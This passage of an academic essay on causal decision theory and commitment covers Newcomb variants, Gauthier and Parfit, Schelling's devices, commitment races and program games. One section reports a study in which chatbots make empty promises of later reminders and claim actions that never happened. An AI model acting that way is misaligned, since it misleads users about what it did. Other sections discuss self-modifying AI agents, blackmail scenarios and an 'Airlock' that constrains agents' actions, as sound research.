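An agent can make a commitment without signing a contract or taking any visible step. Neal notes that merely deliberating before the predictor fills the boxes might influence the prediction, which is why his version of the problem gives participants ample time to think afterwards. An analyst should therefore consider what the agent was thinking about before the predictor examined her, as well as anything she signed.

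An agent often won't know which predictors she will meet. In Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon tries to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon puts $1 million in an opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but those committed to one-boxing in the original problem usually find the opaque box empty. If the demon is 99 percent accurate and she meets it after making that commitment, the commitment lowers her expected winnings by $980,000. She should make it only if she thinks she is at least slightly more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon.

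Schwarz considers the two cases equally far-fetched, so he thinks we cannot say in general which disposition is better to have. A commenter on his post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare. Schwarz answered that everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems at all, because real people also care about integrity and their reputations. The commenter still seems right about frequency, and this can give a CDT agent a reason to become reliable. If most of the people who will judge her reward reliability, becoming reliable has good effects on average.

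### Son of CDT

A CDT agent that can rewrite its whole decision rule, or write one for a successor, could make all its commitments at once. The rule it would choose is nicknamed Son of CDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an artificial agent rewriting itself at time t would choose to act from then on in whatever way has the best causal consequences as judged from t. It would keep to this even when a fresh causal calculation favoured something else.

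The timing of a commitment matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before anyone copies it. If it makes itself cooperate, the copy will inherit the change, and the agent will get 2 instead of 1.

Suppose the agent misses that chance, but each copy can rewrite itself after the copying. Neither copy can affect the other by rewriting itself, so each stays a defector, for the same reason as the psychological twins, and gets a payoff of 1. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, the agent has the same preferences before and after the copying. It reaches different conclusions because it can affect less afterward.

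According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a successor that a CDT agent writes will take one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and inferred what the successor would do. Any agents the successor writes will treat predictors the same way, and the dividing line will still be the moment when the first CDT agent wrote its successor's code.

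An agent gains from committing only if her commitment causally affects the prediction, and committing before the prediction is made does not guarantee that. Suppose tomorrow's predictor never meets the agent and instead works from a brain scan she had yesterday. He will make his forecast after she commits, but her commitment cannot affect it. Committing would therefore cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, as it would with the predictor who filled his boxes yesterday.

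She may be unsure whether it does. Let s be the probability that the predictor will use a fresh examination instead of the old scan. Committing is then worth

$$980{,}000\,s - 1{,}000$$

which is positive when s is above about 0.00102. The same sum applies if she does not know whether the predictor has examined her yet. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being and also finds a threshold. Whether the agent takes one box or two depends on the probability she gives to the order in which they move.

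With these stakes, a CDT agent will commit if she has even a small doubt about the timing. But if she is certain that the prediction rests on old information, she will not commit, however accurate the predictor is.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case in which this exception for old information is very expensive. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty can predict the agent perfectly once he has its source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He is risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is confident the agent will pay.

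Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent knows that the researcher is about to steal its code, it can first rewrite that code so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher will then see from the code that the agent would refuse, and he won't release the virus. The agent would pay up to $100 million for the chance to make this change.

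In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can still rewrite itself before he decides what to do. He knows it can, so he uses the original code to predict whether it will.

| | He predicts that it will commit to refusing | He predicts that it will not |
|---|---|---|
| It commits to refusing | $0 | −$150 million |
| It does not commit | $0 | −$100 million |

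This is Newcomb's problem with the agent's decision whether to rewrite its code in place of the choice of boxes. The researcher's prediction depends on what a simulated agent running the old code does, and nothing the real agent does now can affect that. If the simulated agent commits, the researcher leaves the real one alone whatever it does. If the simulated agent does not commit, the real one will face the virus and will be better off if it can pay. The CDT agent therefore doesn't commit. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. He would have left the agent alone if he had predicted that it would commit.

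The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. If it assigns probability q to the simulated agent not committing, it expects committing to cost $50 million × q. Soares and Fallenstein note that q could be 1 without contradiction, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the protection.

Letting the agent rewrite itself earlier would not help. The researcher relies on the code as its programmers first wrote it, and the agent can only rewrite itself after that. The agent cannot change what the original code contains, even if the researcher has not stolen it yet.

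The result depends on his relying entirely on the old code. Suppose he will check the current version with probability s before he acts, and the agent is sure that its old code indicates that it would pay. Committing to refuse then saves $100 million if he checks and costs an extra $50 million if he doesn't, so it is worthwhile when 100s > 50(1 − s), or s > 1/3. The agent would like to send him its new code, but he has a reason not to read it.

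### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier had already built a moral theory on the choice of a disposition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what they expect to be best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they believe to be constrained maximisers too and defect against everyone else. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Gauthier concluded that it is rational under certain conditions to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

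Those conditions include how well people can read one another. Gauthier thought that we are "translucent", so that others can often, but not always, tell what we are disposed to do. His condition is easy to derive for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers among the people one might meet. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximiser recognises a constrained one who mistakes him for one of her own kind. He then exploits her, getting 5 while she gets 0. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are

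$$U(\text{constrained}) = 1 + 2rp - (1-r)q$$
$$U(\text{straightforward}) = 1 + 4rq$$

The constrained disposition is better when

$$\frac{p}{q} > 2 + \frac{1-r}{2r}$$

If constrained maximisers make up half the population, they must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited when they meet a straightforward maximiser. If they make up only a tenth, the ratio must be above 6.5. The ratio must be above 2 however common they are.

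The formula treats r as fixed while one person chooses her disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to include accidental exploitation, but argues that it applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions rationally, r depends on which disposition is rational to choose, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

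So far, a CDT agent could agree with Gauthier, since becoming a constrained maximiser causes other people to treat her differently. She would add only that the change must affect how they judge her. If they judged her from last year's records, becoming trustworthy today would not win their cooperation.

According to MacIntosh's outline in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier went on to argue that once it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) rejects this step in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

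In one of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational. But under its influence, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber had seen the man take the drug and already knew its effects. In this version, burning the manuscripts does no good, but it still results from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational.

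Gauthier tried to limit when it is rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit describes two people on a desert island, one of whom regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim makes himself disposed to ignore threats, which is his best chance of staying free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the victim to ignore this threat and die. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replied that even if the disposition had saved the man's life years earlier, that would be no reason to die for a coconut now.

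Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is advantageous. Parfit thinks this would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they negotiate an agreement, but once they have to carry it out, they may do better by losing that disposition.

Parfit accepts that we should acquire useful dispositions. The standard self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory both imply that a person should make herself trustworthy if that will be best for her. The theories differ on whether it is rational for her to keep a promise later when doing so is worse for her. Parfit's position matches that of a CDT defender who would cultivate a disposition to one-box but still calls one-boxing irrational.

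### How the best policy depends on the standpoint

A disposition can be worth having during the negotiation but not during the performance, so we have to specify when we are assessing it. We have to do the same when assessing ex ante optimality in general. In the example with two predictors, suppose the agent could have committed two days ago, before either predictor examined her, or could wait until both have finished.

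| When she commits | Value for yesterday's predictor | Value for tomorrow's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Two days ago | +$979,000 | +$979,000 |
| Today | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| After both examinations | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Two days ago, before either predictor had examined the agent, the best policy was to take one box from each. Today, after the first examination but before the second, the best policy is to take both boxes from yesterday's predictor and one box from tomorrow's. After both examinations, the best policy is to take both boxes from each. CDT gives the right causal answer each time, and the answers differ because the agent can influence fewer predictions as time passes. A claim that a policy is ex ante optimal under CDT therefore needs to specify the time at which the policy is evaluated.

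Whether an agent can commit in time also depends on how the predictor works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT still recommends taking both boxes from every standpoint after her birth, so she never has a chance to make a useful commitment. Cooper and colleagues themselves use an evidential notion of ex ante optimality, under which one-boxing is the best policy.

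An agent's programmer may be able to choose before the prediction is made. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT itself recommends building agents that refuse to pay blackmailers, although it recommends paying once the virus is out. A programmer who uses CDT should therefore make the trading agent refuse, since she is writing it before there is any code to steal. But if the researcher had already used old records of the programmer to predict what she would write, she would be in the same position as her agent. Her choice of code would come too late to affect his prediction, and she would have a causal reason to write an agent that pays.

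According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that the chooser has in effect already decided before the prediction is made, even if she first considers the question afterwards, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. Her decision would then be a cause of the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. If Neal is right, the predictor examined only one of the causes of her decision, and she can still change her mind without changing what the predictor saw.

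In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) is attracted to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to from some earlier state of knowledge. He admits that it is extremely unclear which state that should be, or which policy one would have wanted from it.

### Whether self-modification can repair CDT

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that CDT cannot be repaired in this way. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Soares and Fallenstein add that the replacement would also be unsatisfactory, because anyone with the agent's original code could still exploit it. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different theory, under which an agent chooses as if its choice determined what its decision procedure does wherever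 that procedure runs. As far as they know, an agent using this theory would not want to replace it in any problem they consider fair.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay illustrates the limitation with two friends who believe in CDT. They discuss Newcomb's problem, devise a better rule for such cases and adopt it because of its good effects. They will then take one box if the predictor examines them after the talk, but both boxes if he examined them before it, even if he correctly foresaw how the talk would end.

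Causalists can reply that an agent's reasons for adopting a rule do not show that the rule is correct. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, illustrates this reply with a superintelligence that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. It may be rational to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be false. Parfit reports a similar objection that Shelly Kagan made to Gauthier. If the standard self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it does not matter that it implies that we should believe Gauthier's.

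This reply seems right, and it blocks the inference from "CDT recommends adopting another rule" to "the other rule is the true theory of rational choice". But Soares and Yudkowsky also have a more direct argument. Schwarz, in his review of functional decision theory, takes them to hold that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that measure, it counts against CDT that its followers foresee that they will do badly. Carlsmith suggests that such arguments should focus on changes whose advantages are robust, or on problems we regard as fair. Schwarz doubts that fairness will help, because he sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's original problem.

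Soares and Fallenstein agree with causalists that in Retro Blackmail, the agent's decision to rewrite itself has no effect on the simulated agent. But they argue that the simulated agent will consider the same change and reach the same conclusion, so the real agent should reason as if its decision settled both. A causalist answers that an outcome the commitment doesn't cause is no reason to make it. The simulated agent would have reached its conclusion whatever the real one did, and with that conclusion fixed, a commitment to refuse can only add $50 million to the loss.

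Retro Blackmail therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself, since anyone who accepts the causal argument for taking both boxes has the same reason to accept it here. But it does show that a common defense of CDT agents who lose money to predictors, that they would have bound themselves if they could, does not always hold. The trading agent was able to bind itself before the researcher made his decision, and it chose not to because of CDT.

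## Making a commitment bind, and keeping it from misfiring

A CDT agent who has found a commitment worth making still needs something to hold her to it when she is tempted to break it. She also has to make the commitment before other people decide how to treat her, and they have to see it and believe it. The traveller in the desert makes his promise in time, and the driver hears it but has no reason to believe it.

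### Devices that change the later choice

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own later choices. The most drastic way to do this is to remove an option. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows this. The traveller could likewise order his bank to send the driver $100 as soon as his phone reaches town, with no way to cancel.

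He could instead leave himself the choice but attach a penalty to refusing. Suppose he posts a bond that he will lose if he doesn't pay. Let G be what he gains by breaking his promise, F the size of the bond and e the probability that someone actually enforces it. He will keep his promise if

$$eF > G$$

Refusing to pay saves him $100, so if enforcement is certain, any bond above $100 is enough. If enforcement works 80 percent of the time, the bond must be above $125. If he also gives later losses only half weight, like the impatient person in Strotz's problem, the bond must be above $250. By the same rule, the $2,000 penalty in Everitt and colleagues' contract outweighs the $1,000 in Newcomb's transparent box if a court would enforce it more than half the time.

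Who receives the bond also matters. Suppose a friend holds the traveller's $150 bond and may keep it if he refuses to pay the driver. In town, the traveller can offer her $50 to return the bond. She would get nothing if he paid the driver, so she accepts, and he has spent $50 instead of $100. A driver who foresees this bargain will not trust the bond. If the bond goes to the driver instead, the traveller can't make this bargain, because the driver won't release the bond for less than his fare.

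Removing an option binds an agent more firmly than a penalty does, but it also binds her when she has a good reason to break her word. Suppose the traveller has a 5 percent chance of needing his last $100 in town for medicine worth $1,000 to him. If he has given the irrevocable bank order, he goes without the medicine. If he has posted a $150 bond instead, he can buy the medicine and forfeit the bond, which leaves him $850 better off than the bank order would. Being able to break his word is therefore worth $42.50 to him on average, and it costs the driver nothing if the driver receives the bond.

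Schelling's other devices work through other people. An agent can hand the later choice to a delegate who will want to carry out the plan, such as a debt collector working on commission, as long as she can't dismiss him when the time comes. She can also stake her reputation, if the people she will deal with later can see what she does. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that contracts don't cover every case and cost money to enforce, and that reputation works only if monitoring is accurate and players are patient.

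Schlegel and Sun add a commitment that people can't make, which is to forget. They imagine an American agent who wants to sell the Soviet Union a list of American spies. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, and once its officers have read the names, they have no more reason to pay than the traveller has in town. If the buyer could take a pill that erased the names from his memory unless he bought them, the seller could safely let him look. A computer program can do something similar inside a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that lets outsiders verify what code is running. However, Schlegel and Sun report that attackers have extracted information from such hardware, for example by watching how it uses memory.

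### Commitments that the other side can see

In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use a game between a leader and a follower to show the possible gain from a visible commitment. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If she commits to B and he sees the commitment, he plays R and she gets 3.

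She can do better still by committing to randomise. If she plays T with probability p, the follower gets p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so he is willing to play R if p is at most 2/3. When he plays R, her expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is about 3.67 at p = 2/3. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, so if the leader doubts that he will choose R, she can make p slightly smaller.

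Mishra and colleagues draw the game as a causal graph with a node for each player's act and another for each player's decision rule, which determines the act. Arrows run into each rule from whatever the player considers in choosing it, including the payoffs and the other player's rule. A commitment is an intervention that fixes the leader's rule from outside. It cuts the arrows into her rule but keeps the arrow from her rule to the follower's, so only the follower still adapts to the other player.

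The follower can adapt only to commitments he knows about. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still expects T and plays L. Mishra and colleagues say that she then gets 2, but by their own payoffs she gets 1, which is less than if she had not committed.

In practice the follower may see the commitment imperfectly. Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a little noise can destroy the advantage of moving first. Suppose the leader irrevocably chooses T or B, and the follower then receives a report of her choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If he is already sure that she plays B, he will treat a report of T as a mistake and play R anyway. But then she could switch to T and get 4 instead of 3, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for her to play T and him to play L regardless of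 the report. She gets 2, even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. In this game, the leader's payoff is 1 lower if she plays B instead of T, whatever the follower does, and 2 higher if the follower plays R instead of L. She is therefore indifferent between T and B if playing B raises the chance of R by exactly one half.

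In one equilibrium that satisfies this condition, the leader plays B about 98 percent of the time. After a report of T, the follower is two-thirds confident that she played T, which makes L and R equally good for him. He always plays R after a report of B, and plays it with a probability of about 0.49 after a report of T. The leader's payoff is about 2.99 and approaches 3 as the error rate shrinks.

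Van Damme and Hurkens showed that almost all two-player games of this kind have an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and they argued that players have reason to settle on it. But the equilibrium in which the leader gets 2 still exists, as does one with random choices in which she gets about 2.01. When observation is noisy, whether the leader keeps her advantage therefore depends on which equilibrium the follower expects.

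Bagwell's follower ignores the report because he thinks he already knows what the leader did. Newcomb's predictor does not ignore his evidence, since the problem stipulates that he acts on his examination of the chooser. A real driver, however, might ignore the evidence in a traveller's face. If drivers were certain that all travellers pay, they would stop studying faces, and travellers would lose their reason to be reliable.

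### Contracts and promises of AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a commitment device for AI agents that buy services and handle documents on people's behalf. The parties write their agreement as precise clauses in a formal language. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through it. To make a payment or send a document, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will hold in every case that the system's model of that action allows. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Like Schelling's burnt bridge, this removes options, but only those that the agent cannot prove are within the contract.

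In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a €300 fee. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the hotel meets the required rating, so the booking does not go through. Once the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings and a visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. Neither side faces the hitchhiker's problem, because the family cannot withhold the fee after the agent has done the work, and the agency cannot collect it beforehand.

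Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever its motives. The proof assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's control routine starts the contract within its clauses and keeps it there, and that the Airlock runs as designed. The guarantee extends to the family's actual money and passport only if the system's records remain accurate and the clauses express what the family wants. If a contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could satisfy it with a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have computer-checked proofs of their results but have not evaluated whether agents can find the required proofs in time and at an acceptable cost.

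AI agents make many promises of later action that nothing in their tools or set-up can carry out. A chatbot makes such a promise if it answers "I will remind you tomorrow" but runs only when the user writes to it. To study these promises, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

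When these models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9 percent of their responses failed. Most of the failures were empty promises, and the rest were claims about actions that never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model, graded the responses and tended to find too many failures. After allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate at no less than 31.5 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of its own responses, but it graded those too.

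Tang and colleagues tested three remedies on the open-weight models. Telling a model what it could not do between messages reduced failures by 20.9 percentage points when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. Instructing it to schedule any later action or admit that it could not act removed more failures, but models with a scheduler then refused more requests they could have met. Checking each response and rewriting the faulty ones reduced failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, and added few refusals. Rewriting made the responses more honest but did not set any reminders. A user who wants to rely on a model's promise to act later has to find out what will carry it out, as the driver did.

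### Commitment races

Reliable devices also allow people to make commitments that they will regret. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Go straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If neither driver can commit and neither has reason to expect the other to give way, each goes straight with probability 0.1. Swerving and going straight are then both worth −1 on average, and the drivers crash 1 percent of the time.

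A driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 10, because her opponent would rather swerve and lose 10 than crash and lose 100. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a driver doing this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But her opponent may throw his out at the same moment, and then they crash.

Suppose each driver has one chance to commit to going straight, at the same time, and sees only afterwards whether the other has done so. Let c be the probability that the other driver commits. The two options are worth

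$$U(\text{commit}) = 10(1-c) - 100c$$
$$U(\text{hold back}) = -10c - (1-c)$$

A driver who holds back has to swerve if the other has committed, and otherwise plays the ordinary game, which is worth −1. Committing is better if c, the probability that the other driver commits, is below 11/101, or about 0.109. If both drivers commit with this probability, neither can gain by changing, and each expects about −1.98. Being able to commit nearly doubles their expected losses and doubles the risk of a crash to about 2 percent.

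Either driver would gain by committing a moment before the other. If she commits first and he sees it in time, her payoff rises from −1.98 to 10. He has the same reason to commit before she does, so each wants to commit earlier and earlier.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialists can get caught in races of this kind. He defines consequentialists as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malicious behaviour produced their present options. He warns that these agents will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can sometimes be disastrous. He suggests that people may be creating such a situation by building artificial general intelligence and letting it modify itself, though he labels his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

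CDT agents are consequentialists in the sense that they choose by what their actions will cause. In a game of chicken, a CDT agent swerves if the other driver has already thrown out his steering wheel, and it doesn't matter to her that he did it to make her swerve. Anyone who can predict this has a reason to commit before she does.

### Threats and the ultimatum game

Schelling observed that a promise is a burden to its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat is a burden when it fails. Suppose a blackmailer demands $40 and threatens to do $100 of damage if the victim refuses. Doing the damage would cost him $20, so he would not want to carry out the threat after a refusal and has to bind himself to it. Once he is bound, a CDT victim pays, as the trading agent did once the virus was out.

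Let y be the blackmailer's probability that the victim will pay. Making the threat is worthwhile for him if

$$40y > 20(1-y)$$

which means that y must be above one third. If the victim visibly commits to refusing before he binds himself, y falls to zero and he leaves her alone. But if each commits without seeing what the other has done, he carries out the threat, and they lose $20 and $100. They are racing to commit, just as the drivers were.

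Yudkowsky claims that CDT agents and the successors they build lose all such contests. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Yudkowsky's responder follows logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes his and Soares's functional decision theory, and predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. A CDT proposer treats her policy as fixed, so he offers $9.99 and keeps one cent.

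Building a successor that never offers more than $5 doesn't help the proposer if the responder settled her policy by simulating the original CDT agent and applies it to anything that agent builds. As in Retro Blackmail, the proposer cannot change the simulation, so he expects her to reject $5 from the successor too. A successor that held to $5 would get nothing, while one that met her demand would get a cent, so he builds the one that meets her demand.

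For this to work, the responder has to know she is facing a CDT agent or its successor, and the successor has a good reason to hide its origins. Suppose she cannot tell which proposers will give in, and a fraction w of them will never offer more than $5. Insisting on $9.99 earns her $9.99(1 − w) on average. If she is known to accept $5, she gets $5 from everyone, so insisting is better only if w is less than about one half.

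It is also unclear which agents count as successors. If the responder includes every agent built after the first CDT agent existed, she will make her demand of nearly everyone, including many who will refuse it. If she includes only some of them, a CDT agent has a causal reason to build one she excludes. A CDT agent could also try to bind itself before any such responder exists, when its choice might still affect what she becomes. Yudkowsky answers that she would ignore the attempt.

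However, ignoring a successor that really won't go above $5 costs the responder $5 each time, so she needs a binding commitment of her own. If two agents each insist on $9.99 out of the same $10, both get nothing, whatever decision theory they follow. Yudkowsky seems right that a CDT agent would lose to a responder who had firmly tied her policy to its original code. But that policy may do badly against other agents, and followers of logical decision theory also need a way to avoid making incompatible demands.

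### Committing before knowing enough

A driver in a hurry to commit may not have checked whether her opponent is able to swerve. Let m be the probability that his steering has failed, and suppose that she can find out, but that the delay gives an opponent with working steering a probability k of committing first. If his steering has failed, checking lets her swerve and lose 10 instead of 100. If it works, the delay costs her 20 whenever he commits first. Checking is worthwhile if

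$$90m > 20k(1-m)$$

If k is 10 percent, she should check when the chance of failed steering is above about 2.2 percent.

She can make this calculation only if it has occurred to her that his steering might fail. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who have not thought of some possibilities that matter to their decisions. They worry that commitment races might push early artificial general intelligences to bind themselves while still unaware of such possibilities.

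One of their examples is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Suppose the payoffs are those above, and the predictor moves first and perfectly predicts how Alice will respond. If she would swerve on seeing him go straight, he goes straight and she gets −10. If she would go straight whatever he did, he swerves and she gets 10. Alice therefore commits to going straight.

Alice has not considered that the predictor might be crazy and go straight no matter what he predicts, so she has in effect treated the probability of this, z, as zero. Her commitment is worth 10(1 − z) − 100z, while being willing to swerve is worth −10, so the commitment is better only if z is below 2/11, about 0.18.

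Suppose she sees him going straight and realises he may be crazy. If she could still choose freely, she would swerve under CDT. If she follows an updateless policy, which she judges from her standpoint before she observed anything, and keeps using her original beliefs, she goes straight and crashes.

Macé and colleagues recommend that she reconsider the commitment in what they call an open-minded way. She should ask what probability she would have given a crazy predictor at the start if she had thought of it, and which policy would then have been best. If that probability is 0.3, she drops the commitment and swerves. In the discussion of the post, one of them says this is better than continuing to judge the commitment as her less aware self would have.

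If her answer is 0.05, though, she keeps the commitment and crashes into a driver she now knows to be crazy. Being open-minded corrects mistakes that come from overlooking a possibility, but it doesn't protect Alice from losing a gamble she would have accepted knowing the risk. She also has to work out what she would have believed in circumstances that never arose, which raises Carlsmith's question about which earlier state of knowledge to use. And her opponent now has a reason to tell her stories about crazy drivers, because she will swerve if he can persuade her that z should have been above 0.18.

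### Conditional commitments and less harmful conflicts

A driver who worries that the other driver will commit at the same time can make her own commitment conditional. She could commit to going straight unless the other driver has also committed, in which case she will swerve. If both drivers do this, both will swerve.

| | Other commits conditionally | Other commits unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
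| Commit conditionally | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Commit unconditionally | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken again. Each driver now wants to commit unconditionally while the other commits conditionally.

To remove this advantage, a driver needs a policy that punishes the other driver for using it. She could commit to swerving if his policy is to swerve against her, and to going straight otherwise. An opponent who can read this policy before choosing his own gets 0 if he reciprocates and −100 if he goes straight, so he reciprocates. But if he has already committed to going straight, they crash. Such commitments may also fail in games where the two sides disagree about what is fair, since each may punish the other for asking too much.

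A compulsory delay would help with commitments that nobody had time to read. Each driver announces a commitment but can confirm or withdraw it a day later, after seeing what the other has announced. If both have announced that they will go straight, they find out while they can still withdraw. But someone has to enforce the delay, and the drivers may then compete over who withdraws.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer tried instead to make conflicts less harmful without settling who should win them. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the drivers send representatives to play Chicken for them, in padded cars that reduce the loss from a crash from 100 to 20. If the representatives take the padding into account, each goes straight half the time instead of one time in ten.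 They then crash a quarter of the time, and each driver's expected loss rises from 1 to 5.

Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, the drivers would therefore tell their representatives to play as if a crash still had a payoff of −100. Whatever the representatives then do, neither driver is worse off than without the padding, and both are better off by 80 if there is a crash. This makes the improvement safe, because the drivers can accept it without estimating how likely a crash is. In the commitment race, where the risk of a crash was about 2 percent, it would raise each driver's expected payoff from −1.98 to about −0.40.

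Even with the padding, the winner gets 10 and the loser loses 10, so each driver still wants her representative to commit first. The drivers may also disagree about which kind of padding to adopt if one kind protects one driver better and another kind protects the other. And each has to be sure that the other's representative will play as if crashes were very harmful. A driver whose representative secretly knew about the padding could exploit an opponent who still feared a crash. Human representatives can rarely prove what instructions they have received, but a driver represented by a computer program can publish its code.

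## Playing through programs that others can read or simulate

If both drivers send programs to play for them and publish the code, each program can read the other's code before acting and make its own act depend on what the other will do. This may allow two strangers to cooperate even if they play only once and no court can enforce a deal.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act for her. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an act in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz defined a pair of programs as a program equilibrium if neither player could raise her expected payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the acts the programs output need not be a Nash equilibrium of the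 ordinary game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs can also sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium. His program cooperates if the other program's text exactly matches its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

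He also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Roughly, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Programs can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also sustain a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, which gives the first player 1.5 on average and the second 4. Because more than one deal is possible, players who can read each other's code still have to settle which one to make.

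The exact-copy program is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. So does writing one in C++ and the other in Python. Two players who think of the program independently will almost certainly write different text and get 1 each. To cooperate, they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot do.

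### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. Critch's FairBot searches for a mathematical proof, shorter than some limit of k characters, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the formal system it searches in proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets a payoff of 0.

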